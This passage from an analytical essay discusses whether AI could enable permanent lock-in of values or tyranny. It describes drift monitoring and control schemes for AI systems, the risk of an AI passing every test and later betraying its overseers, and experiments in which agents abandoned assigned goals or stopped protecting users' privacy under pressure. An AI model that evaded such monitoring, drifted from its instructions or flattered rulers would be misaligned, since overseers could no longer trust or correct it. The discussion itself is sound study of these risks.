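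Using different models does not guarantee independence either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that across 568 forecasting questions, the errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

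These were mistakes about facts and forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence about values. But models from different companies at least have different designers. One institution's AI systems would probably have more in common, and an argument that changed one system's values might change the values of all the others.

### The same words can come to mean something else

A value can be stored perfectly and still be interpreted in different ways. The American constitution has guaranteed everyone the equal protection of the laws since 1868. In 1896 the Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation was compatible with this guarantee, and in 1954, with the wording unchanged, it ruled that segregated public schools violated it.

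An institution could try to solve this by preserving an interpreter along with the text. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines a world power that trains an AGI to understand and enforce its constitution, then reloads the original AGI whenever it needs to check later versions. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

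But the revived interpreter would have to learn about a world it had never seen. Suppose the founders told it to protect "every person", and ten thousand years later it must decide whether two digital minds that have merged count as one person or two. Somebody must explain merging to it, and the explanation might determine its answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving several fresh copies the same evidence in different orders. If the order changes the verdict, the institution knows that something other than the original values is influencing the decision. The institution could also have a less-informed copy question a better-informed one, to check whether the extra knowledge has led the second copy to break a rule that the original would never have wanted broken.

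Some questions might still divide the copies. A cautious institution could choose an imperfect but safe option and keep its AI systems away from the subject afterwards. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy and stop technological progress to prevent new questions from coming up. That would make its values very stable, even if they were incoherent, but without new technology the institution might be unable to leave Earth when the planet became uninhabitable.

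Current AI agents show on a small scale how meaning can change without any storage fault. Many keep long-term notes by repeatedly summarising older ones. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how these notes gradually drift from the truth as each summary leaves something out. For example, "prefers not to fly at night if there is a good alternative" might become "dislikes night flights" and then "never book night flights", even if the computer stores every version perfectly. The agent can avoid this drift if it can go back to the original note, which is why preserved originals are so important to the argument.

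### Hanson's objection from organisations and software

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality brings stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, but their values often change greatly. Individuals change their values too. Software can last forever, but Hanson notes that people often change what it does and that it "consistently rots".

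His examples from organisations are weaker than they look, because organisations are made up of people who come and go. A company founded by engineers may care about different things once accountants run it. An institution staffed by copies of the same AI system would avoid this turnover, which is one of the main reasons nations and firms are unstable, though this doesn't show that the institution would be stable.

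Software decay is a better objection. An old program stops working because the machines, file formats and other programs around it have changed, even though its own bits are intact, and each repair can introduce new faults. An institution could slow this decay by changing less, or by running old programs on simulated versions of old machines, as people do with early video games. But to keep growing and learning, it will have to update its software, and each update could change its values.

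Hanson also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part of its software. If it did, the institution could copy that part exactly and let the rest learn freely. In humans, values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so learning something new can change what a person wants. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that AGI may be like this too, and their proposals for checking drift are mostly meant for that case.

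### Making AI follow the intended values

Before an institution can check its AI systems for drift, it has to give them the right values. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Researchers call this the alignment problem. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that humanity currently knows less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling people.

Emulating the founders' brains might not preserve their regime, even though the emulations would start with the founders' values. People care about themselves as well as their ideals, so if a ruler made a thousand copies of himself, each might want its own comfort and status, and they could end up fighting one another. They might also keep changing their minds, as ordinary people do.

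Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore expect new AI designs to work better, and they argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the alignment problem than today's companies face. It could use AI of roughly human ability, which is easier to supervise than superintelligence. It could spend years examining each system, because it could prevent anyone from building a faster rival. It could also tolerate small errors. For example, an AI enforcing a weapons ban could judge some borderline cases differently from the institution's founders, as long as it stopped the obvious violations.

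But much of this help arrives only after the institution has won. While still competing with other states or companies, it might have to use powerful AI that it did not fully understand. If that AI had the wrong goals, there might be no later opportunity to fix them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge this danger. They think that failure to solve alignment would probably leave AI systems in control rather than return the world to ordinary human politics, so the alignment problem is a serious obstacle for a would-be dictator without making everyone else safer.

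### Checking for drift

Even if an AI system starts with the right values, those values may change as it learns. Digital error correction would not prevent this, because the computer would be working correctly. An AI that manages a mine has to learn about geology, machinery and the local workers, and some of what it learns might affect its goals.

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes to manage this with resets and supervision. AI systems with short tasks could return to a tested state after each one. Those with longer tasks could work under less experienced copies of themselves. For instance, an AI researcher might spend years on a problem while a supervisor that had spent much less time on it approved each new design. The supervisor would be less likely to have drifted and could still block anything obviously dangerous. When the right decision was unclear, all of these systems would defer to a central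 interpreter of the institution's values.

Testers cannot create every situation, so an AI might behave well in every test and betray the institution only after seeing something they were unable to produce. One theoretical example is the solution to a mathematical puzzle that is very hard to solve but easy to check. The institution could place an AI under special supervision whenever the AI met something new, or try to read its internal computations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote enough resources could eventually build AGI whose computations it could read. Much of their confidence in controlling drift depends on that guess.

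### Do current AI systems keep their goals?

Researchers have recently begun to test whether AI agents keep the goals they are given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. For example, they told each model to maximise profits, then sent it news and emails urging it to care more about carbon emissions. All four drifted to some extent. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift), they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the profit instruction was brief. More forceful instructions reduced drift a lot. The best model kept its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a novel.

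Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that models from 2025 did better than earlier ones on the same test, showing almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. But when the researchers gave them the records of an older, weaker model that had drifted for 30 rounds, several carried on in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. In a second simulation, of ranking hospital patients, most models recovered well, so the effect depends on the task.

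The values a model acquires in training also seem to compete with its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told three coding agents to favour one value over another, such as speed over security, and planted comments in the code supporting the opposite. One agent, GPT-5 mini, at first obeyed the instruction to favour speed, but broke it every time by the ninth of twelve tasks. It hardly drifted when told to favour security. This suggests an institution should train its values into its AI systems instead of just telling them what to do. But one of the other agents stopped protecting users' privacy under similar pressure, so trained values may not be safe either.

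Memory can worsen an AI agent's choices even without any pressure. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's personality, such as a dislike of spending money, then set them tasks where that trait was irrelevant. The memories made all eight models choose worse settings for their actions, at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

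In all of these experiments, the drift came from text the models had read, and the models themselves stayed the same, so a fresh copy that had not read the text would start without drift. The results support frequent resets, but a long project needs records, and a fresh copy can pick up the drift from the records its predecessor left. An institution would have to check what its AI systems read as carefully as it checked the systems themselves.

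The experiments were also tiny compared with the claim, lasting a few dozen steps and mostly offering simple choices between two goals. None followed an AI that kept learning for years and changed internally as it did so, which is the kind of drift that *AGI and Lock-in* finds hardest to rule out. They show that short-term stability varies a great deal between models and can improve quickly, but they provide very little evidence about stability over a million years.

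### Controlling everyone else

An institution with loyal AI systems to run its army, factories and government would no longer depend on people who might refuse to work or obey. Its subjects could harm it only by actively opposing it, and it could watch them.

Constant AI surveillance of everyone might become affordable within decades. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite a 2022 price of about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matches or exceeds a human brain's. At this price, having one AI watch one person all year would cost $87,600, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, roughly six times the world's annual output. If the price fell a thousandfold, the total would be $0.7 trillion, or less than 1% of output. The cost of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold every decade. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take 12 to 39 years.

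Complete surveillance may also be unnecessary. A dominant institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or escaping into space to build one there. It might not need to censor people, because their opinions would have no effect on its loyal AI systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least certain here about computer security, because a single successful hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in a world with many.

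Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Ord estimated the chance of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation as vulnerable as ours would have about a 37% chance of surviving the next million years. An AI-run institution could have much better odds. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity worldwide mainly because dust blocks the sun and kills crops, but computers running on nuclear power would not need crops or catch biological diseases.

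### Rulers who never die and subjects who never rebel

MacAskill adds that technology might prolong a ruler's reign by ending ageing or by letting him live on as a digital mind. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading himself, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no foreign power interfered. But it might be violent, since each copy would have Stalin's ambition and suspicion. Stalin would be safer staffing the regime with AI systems whose only goal was to serve him.

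Even an immortal ruler could change his mind. Advanced technology might prevent that too, by letting people alter their own beliefs and desires directly. A religious fanatic could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would ever weaken it. People might also never want to undo such changes, as when someone chooses to obey a particular teacher and to keep wanting to obey. MacAskill worries that social pressure could lead many ordinary people to alter themselves in these ways.

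Subjects designed to approve of their ruler would have no reason to rebel. Most future minds may be digital, and whoever made them would choose what those minds wanted. Parents or governments might eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children too.

This could happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older generations die and younger ones take up better ideas, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If parents made sure their children shared their moral views, a free society might permanently keep its current moral mistakes.

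Building loyal AI and designing contented digital subjects both depend on alignment, the unsolved problem of reliably giving an artificial mind the goals its makers intend. Designing contented human children would be harder still, because it would also require understanding the brain. If alignment proves impossible, most of the technological reasons to expect permanent rule fail together. Ending biological ageing doesn't depend on alignment, but a long-lived dictator with human officers could still lose power in a coup.

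### The end of surprises

New technologies have often upset the existing order. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and agriculture favoured more hierarchical societies. MacAskill expects this source of change to weaken as fewer inventions remain to be made, and to disappear if civilisation ever discovers everything it can. AI could also give rulers much better forecasts, making them less likely to lose power through their own mistakes.

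Dictators tend to receive bad information because people are afraid to tell them the truth. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests. The state took grain based on these figures, and tens of millions of people starved. An AI adviser could not be imprisoned for reporting bad news, and it could check harvests by satellite without asking an official. That would remove one cause of bad information. But a ruler who rewarded flattery might train an AI to flatter him, and he could then make the same mistakes with more confidence.

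Preventing drift could leave a ruler less well informed, because the methods include keeping AI systems away from arguments that might change their values. If one of those arguments was a warning that the regime's policies were failing, the regime might miss it. A ruler with no rivals could survive many such failures, though, so poor information would be more likely to make his government cruel or incompetent than to end it.

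### Competition on Earth and in space

The writer and philanthropist Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because advanced AI might lock in the future. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case and said he was "far from confident" in his thinking about it. He thinks technology could plausibly remove ageing, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters, and the limits on what a government can monitor. It could also weaken the desire for reform, if life became so good that little was left to improve. He thinks competition between societies is the source of change most likely to survive, because advanced states could still attack and threaten one another.

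Karnofsky gives several reasons why competition might end. The first country to develop advanced AI might quickly get centuries ahead of the others. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy and leave each other alone. Settlements in space might be so easy to defend that nobody would attack them.

Hanson doubts the first possibility because he thinks one power could impose its values on the world only if a single AI suddenly leapt far beyond everyone else's abilities, which he considers unlikely. His objection is a reason to think permanent rule less likely, since an institution might never become dominant. It does not affect the claim in *AGI and Lock-in* that a dominant institution could last, because the paper assumes that the institution is already dominant.

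A treaty dividing power would face the same commitment problem as a rising state's promise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that rival states could solve it by jointly designing an AI system that valued their compromise and giving it enough military power to enforce it. This might prevent terrible wars, but it could also make a hurried bargain permanent for people who may have had no part in negotiating it.

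MacAskill considers whether space will be easy to defend. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers learned to overcome them, but he thinks the distances between stars might protect settlers permanently. Whoever claimed a star system first could then keep it. These claims might come soon after an AI-driven surge in technology. He estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it.

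Strong defences would help a tyranny keep what it held, but they would protect its rivals equally well. If several powers settled different parts of space, no single one could conquer the rest. Permanent rule over everyone would therefore require one power to be in control before the others left, or to stop them from leaving. Some of these secure powers might still be tyrannies that nobody could overthrow from outside, but each would rule only its own region.

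Continued competition could also limit which futures remain possible. Karnofsky points out that constant military rivalry might favour beings that work all the time and do little except gather resources. Nobody would have chosen that outcome, and the pressures that produced it would make it hard to escape.

The last possible challengers are aliens, who might be stronger than any civilisation from Earth. Hanson expects us to meet alien rivals in roughly a billion years and concludes that permanent rule is not really the issue. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that aliens are the most likely to upset an otherwise stable order, and they expect first contact to be billions of years away. But even a billion-year tyranny would last more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed so far.

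## How could a long rule become a permanent one?

A regime that faces the same small chance of falling every year will eventually fall. To last for ever, it would have to keep reducing that chance quickly enough. MacAskill thinks rulers could do this in steps, using each period of secure power to prepare a longer one.

### Hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the chance that a regime still in power falls in the next year. The survival probability is the chance that it lasts a given number of years, which we get by multiplying its chances of surviving each year. At a constant hazard of 1% a year, the chance of surviving two years is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Half of such regimes fall within 69 years, and only about 1 in 23,000 lasts a thousand years.

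If the hazard changes over time, the survival probability after t years is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

Here h(u) is the hazard at time u, and the integral adds up all the hazard the regime has faced so far. The chance of survival depends only on this total. A regime that faces a hazard of 1% a year for ten years has the same chance of surviving, about 90%, as one that faces 0.1% a year for a hundred years. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need an average hazard of about 1 in 1.4 million a year.

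Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that something can last for ever only if its total hazard, added up over all future years, stays below some limit. Suppose a regime's hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every fifty years. The total levels off at about 0.72, so 49% of such regimes never fall. If the hazard is instead inversely proportional to the regime's age, so that a regime twice as old is half as likely to fall in the next year, the total grows very slowly but without limit. Every such regime therefore falls eventually, though some last an extremely long time.

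### Lock-in escape velocity

In a Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will hold power for another twenty, then use those twenty years to secure forty more, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket moving fast enough never to fall back.

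The leaders would not need to plan for permanent rule from the start. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, adds that their control could grow in scope as well as duration. A group might at first only make sure that it stays in power, and later fix particular laws or values. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, and he thinks it may already be possible to reach that point.

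*AGI and Lock-in* gives several reasons why a gradual start would be easier. Rulers could spread the cost over centuries, develop the necessary technology as they went, and put off deciding which values to make permanent. They might also begin for defensive reasons. If AI sped up wars and shifts of power as much as it sped up research, leaders who only wanted to be safe for their own lifetimes would have to make society far more stable than it is now. Once they had paid for the inspections and enforcement this required, extending their rule much further might cost little.

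Whether the process leads to permanent rule depends on how the chance of failure changes from one stage to the next. Each stage is twice as long as the one before, so seventeen stages cover more than a million years and thirty-seven cover more than a trillion.

| Chance of failure at successive stages | Lasts a million years | Lasts a trillion years | Never falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% every time | 17% | 2% | 0% |
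| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the stage) | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Even if the chance of failure stays at 10% at every stage, the rulers become much more secure, because each stage is twice as long as the one before. But none of these regimes lasts forever. A regime can last forever only if its chances of failure at all stages add up to a finite sum. If they start at 10% and halve at each stage, they add up to 20%. If they shrink as in the middle row, their sum grows without limit, so every regime eventually falls.

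The difference between the last two rows matters less ethically than mathematically, because a tyranny with a 65% chance of lasting a trillion years would be an existential catastrophe by any reasonable standard, even if it were certain to end eventually.

### What growing power would have to do

More power protects a ruler only from dangers that power can reduce. Stalin eliminated one rival after another, but this did not stop him from aging. A future ruler might prevent aging and still face other dangers, such as a fault in every copy of the regime's software or an encounter with aliens.

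Even a tiny danger that never goes away is enough to prevent permanence. Suppose a regime removes every threat except one, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending it each year. Its chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 22,000, roughly the same as the chance of lasting a thousand years with a 1% risk of failure each year. In the first stage, which lasts ten years, the danger adds only 0.01 percentage points to the chance of failure. But the seventeenth stage lasts about 655,000 years, and failure during it would be more than 99% likely. The rulers would have to keep reducing the danger just to stop the chance of failure from rising as the stages got longer.

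Outside shocks are also one reason to think that the effects of good changes do not last. The philosopher Christian Tarsney calls these shocks "exogenous nullifying events", according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper. They could undo a tyrant's work too. The rulers might find some easier to prevent than others, and they could not prepare for one they had never thought of.

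MacAskill's argument also assumes that the rulers will keep wanting to extend their rule, and his Forethought essay gives several reasons to expect this. Whatever people value, power helps them protect it, and leaving the future open might seem reckless to someone who fears that fascists or communists will take over. Rulers who expected to live indefinitely would also benefit personally from staying in power. These are good reasons to expect rulers to try, but weaker reasons to expect every attempt to succeed, since many past rulers wanted permanent power just as much and failed to get it.

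The same process could work in humanity's favour. In MacAskill's example, the country that leads in AI pauses the development of its most advanced systems for a month. Its leaders may then decide they need another month, and then several more. Similarly, a global convention could write a one-year constitution, then meet again to renegotiate it. The aim would be to give people the time they need to think before they decide anything permanent.

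Jacob Watts, a reader of the post, replied that the argument about rulers assumes their motives stay the same, while people who stop to think may change theirs, so it is less clear why each pause should lead to a longer one. He also noted that a series of ever longer constitutions could be a gradual slide into lock-in. This is a fair objection, because MacAskill's version is benign only if people can decline to renew the arrangement. If the institution writing the constitutions also controlled the army, people might lose that choice without anyone intending it.

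### The argument from the other side

Lock-in would be what mathematicians call an "absorbing state", a condition that a system can enter but never leave. If a free society has some fixed chance of entering such a state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.01% a year, the probability is about 10% after a thousand years, 63% after ten thousand and more than 99% after fifty thousand.

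*AGI and Lock-in* considers this a solid reason to expect that society will eventually lock in some of its features. Karnofsky describes the same asymmetry. A society that opposes lock-in can change its mind again and again, but one that favours it may need only a few years to make it permanent.

Engineers use the same mathematics for buildings. *A generalized framework for performance-based earthquake engineering* (2026) models a building that earthquakes can damage and engineers can repair, unless it collapses. In the model, the chance of collapse over a long enough period is 100% for good and bad buildings alike. Engineers can't use that figure to choose between buildings, so they have to study how a building performs before it collapses. Likewise, we can't infer from the certainty of eventual lock-in whether it will take a century or a million years.

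The argument also depends on the yearly chance staying above some minimum. If the chance started at 0.01% and halved every thousand years, the probability that society ever became locked in would be only about 13%. A society might lower the yearly chance by dividing power more securely or by getting better at spotting would-be dictators. A good reply, from *AGI and Lock-in*, is that a society that has made every stable state permanently unlikely has already stabilised something important about itself. This supports the claim that some kind of lock-in is likely, but the lock-in might be only a lasting protection against tyranny.

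### Competing end states

A permanent tyranny is one of several states that humanity might enter and never leave. Humanity could also go extinct, or establish a good order that permanently prevents tyranny. Whichever of these happens first would rule out the other two.

Suppose that each year there is a 0.01% chance of bad lock-in, a 0.02% chance of extinction and a 0.01% chance of good lock-in. The total is 0.04%, so half of all possible histories reach one of the three within about 1,700 years. Eventually, a quarter of histories end in bad lock-in, half in extinction and a quarter in good lock-in, in proportion to the yearly chances. If bad lock-in were the only possible outcome, every history would eventually end in it.

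If all three chances were ten times smaller, a quarter of histories would still end in tyranny, but they would take ten times as long to get there. The outcome depends on the chances' relative sizes, while their overall size affects only the timing. If people halved the yearly chance of bad lock-in and left the others alone, the share of histories ending in tyranny would fall from 25% to about 14%. *Applications of Finite Markov Chain Models to Management* (2016) describes the general method, which also works when a society passes through several temporary conditions first, each with its own chances.

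Real chances would change over time, and a tyranny might not be inescapable. If people had a one-in-a-million chance each year of escaping it and returning to an open society, every tyranny would eventually end, and after enough millions of years almost every history would have ended in extinction or a good order. But the average tyranny would still have lasted a million years, so judging the danger only by where histories finally end would be a mistake.

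### Can past durations tell us about permanence?

The Lindy effect is the tendency for things that have lasted a long time to last longer still. For example, a book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. If regimes follow this pattern, an old dictatorship should be harder to remove than a new one, which might suggest that a sufficiently old one would never fall.

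In a common version of the rule, a thing has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. A 75-year-old regime would then have a 50% chance of reaching 150, a 7.5% chance of reaching 1,000, and about a 1 in 13,000 chance of reaching a million. Its chance of lasting forever would be zero, because its risk of ending at any given time falls only in inverse proportion to its age. So even if the rule held exactly, it would support the possibility of very long regimes but not permanent ones.

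Ord also shows that the effect can appear even when no regime is becoming more secure. If half of all new regimes have a constant hazard of 5% a year and the other half 0.5%, the average starts at 2.75%. After fifty years about 8% of the fragile regimes remain, compared with 78% of the robust ones, so the average hazard among the survivors has fallen to 0.9%. Someone who can't tell which kind a regime is should therefore expect a 50-year-old one to last longer than a new one. But the average can never fall below 0.5%, so the effect fades once nearly all the fragile regimes have gone.

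Historically, dictators who have ruled for a long time are less likely to fall to a coup. That could be because they eliminated their rivals or because the weak dictators had already fallen. Probably both are true, but only the first would help a regime reach lock-in escape velocity, which requires rulers to become safer because of what they do with their power. This makes the pattern hard to use as evidence for escape velocity. To separate the two explanations, we would need to follow individual regimes and measure how vulnerable they were at different times.

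The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long almost anything will last from its age alone. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He assumed that his visit came at a random point in the wall's existence, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting another two years and eight months to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. Gott later tested his method on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. According to Ord, 94% left office within the range Gott had given a 95% chance, assuming that none of the few still in power in 2016 rules past the age of 100.

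The method's ranges are enormous, which makes this success less impressive. For a leader who has been in office for five years, it predicts between 47 days and 195 years more. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, shows that the long end can be unrealistic, since Gott's rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves argues that learning something's age only rules out lifespans shorter than that age, and that the rest of the forecast has to come from what we already knew about things of that kind.

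Records of past regimes are little help in judging how likely rule is to last for very long periods. The 41 ancient empires in Arbesman's study lasted about 220 years on average. Suppose we fit two curves with that average, one where an empire's yearly risk of ending is constant and one where it falls with age. The chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1% with the constant risk and 3% with the falling risk. Among 41 empires, we would expect either none or one to last that long, so the data could hardly tell the curves apart. But the chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 21 million if the risk falls, and far too small to matter if it is constant.

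Ord ran into the same difficulty in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), despite having much better data. Two standard curves fitted AI agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths about equally well, but their estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time differed twentyfold. Forecasts about permanent regimes must extrapolate much further from the data.

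Caves thinks Gott's rule is reasonable only for things with no natural timescale. Political institutions have one, because the people who run them and feel loyal to them are replaced over roughly thirty years. A government run by unageing rulers or AI systems would differ from every government whose lifespan we have recorded, even though it would lack that timescale and so might seem better suited to Gott's rule. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies the Lindy effect to alien technologies and acknowledges that this assumes they develop in the same way as ours. Using the lifespans of human governments to predict how long an AI-run one would last requires a similar assumption, which would have to be wrong for a future regime to last much longer than past ones.

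## Does protecting humanity from extinction raise this risk?

An authority strong enough to stop anyone from destroying civilisation would also be very hard to overthrow. If it watched people closely enough to catch a small group building a terrible weapon, it could also catch a small group planning a revolt. If it could make every government obey its rules on dangerous technology, no government could resist it on other matters. People trying to prevent extinction might therefore build much of what a permanent tyranny would need.

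### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. He adds that people can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

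His main example is a world with "easy nukes". An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had found that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough to make one. Governments could have tried to keep this secret, but other scientists would have rediscovered it. They could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal, so sooner or later people would have started destroying cities.

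The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
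- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few people the "apocalyptic residual". He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes several kinds of vulnerability, which need different remedies.

| Vulnerability | Example | What might make the world safe |
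| --- | --- | --- |
| Small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Near-perfect policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by attacking first | A nuclear first strike that the enemy cannot answer | Global governance |
| Very many people gain from doing a little harm | A much worse form of global warming | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| A technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by everyone able to use it |

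### Why the remedy is so drastic

Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development would be almost impossible, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours avoiding or slowing especially dangerous work, such as research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium with lasers, but doubts that this could deal with every threat.

Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would help little. Suppose 10,000 people are willing, and the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 1 and 10,000. Halving the number of willing people would prevent the disaster only if more than 5,000 attackers were needed, and the chance of that is about 7.5%. Bostrom gives a figure of 5% or 10% for the same reason.

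If mass destruction became easy, policing would have to be nearly perfect to prevent it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause it, whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be lost. The police would have to stop about 99.99% to bring the expected number of cities lost below one.

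Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what this might take. Everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. The officer can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and other people monitor the officers to prevent abuse.

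If even one country lacked such a system, someone there could release an engineered virus that killed billions. Bostrom compares a country that refused the system on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates. Some authority would have to make such a country comply, but the argument from vulnerability does not require that authority to be democratic or even legitimate. Bostrom says that, as far as this argument goes, a superpower able to impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

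Governments might not be able to wait until the danger was obvious. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but a scientific paper could give people a recipe for mass destruction within days. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom acknowledges that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler would only have to turn the system on.

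Bostrom names other dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. People who knew they were being recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or special interest captured it, that could be "game over for political progress", because the government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom says the hypothesis is a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

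### Warnings against world government

People feared that a world government would become a despotism long before nuclear weapons existed. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed that free states form a federation to end war between them. He preferred even a world of separate states to a universal monarchy, in which one power had absorbed all the others. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so such a monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

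Kant expected the despotism he described to collapse because distant places are hard to govern, but fast communication has greatly reduced that difficulty. His federation would also be weak protection in a vulnerable world, because it could not coerce its members. It could not, for example, make a reluctant state search its own laboratories.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney similarly fears top-down world rule. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argued that people are unsafe both under anarchy, where nobody restrains their neighbours, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains their rulers. A single world state could end the danger of war between countries but leave people with no protection from the state itself.

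Caplan thinks efforts to prevent catastrophe could lead directly to totalitarianism. In a passage he reproduced on Econlib, he worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday would be used to justify a world government, and suggested that "unification itself is the greater threat". He argued that moderation and inaction are underrated, since many countries that did nothing special about poverty in the twentieth century grew rich gradually, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. The example applies less well to extinction, which can't be corrected later the way a bad poverty policy can.

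In an essay for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian research organisation, the law professor Ilya Somin objects to world government, though he supports free trade and has little sympathy for nationalism. He values migration as a way of "voting with your feet". A single vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study politics. But someone who moves to another country decides which government they live under, so they have good reason to choose carefully. Nobody could leave a world government, and its voters would also have to judge policies for places they knew very little about.

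He also worries that a democratic world government would not stay democratic. He says that if it had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance over a century would be 37%. The correct figure is about 63%, which makes his argument stronger than he realised; 37% is the chance that it would remain a democracy. The yearly chance might be higher than 1%, since much of the world's population has little or no experience of stable democracy. A world dictatorship with the only nuclear weapons could use them on a rebellious city without fearing retaliation.

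Somin thinks a few major powers could solve most global problems without a world government. If five powers produce most of the world's greenhouse gases, each knows that an agreement will fail if it cheats, so each has a reason to keep its promise. He also cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which states cut the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer. His argument is strong where the major powers cause most of the harm, but weaker for easy nukes, because a group in any country could cause the disaster. The major powers could force smaller countries to monitor their people, but they would then be acting much like a world government.

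### The case for a world authority

Most scholars who favour stronger global institutions do not want one government with the powers of a modern state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, almost nobody in the main academic debates supports a centralised, coercive world state. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) says the subject is returning to mainstream scholarship, with some writers imagining a formal state and others a much looser arrangement.

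Wendt (2003) is an exception. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, he predicts that the historical trend towards fewer states will end in a single world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He thinks the destructive power of modern weapons pushes states towards unity, but that people's desire for recognition makes the outcome inevitable. People and groups want others to accept them as equals with rights and an identity of their own, and they sometimes risk their lives for this recognition.

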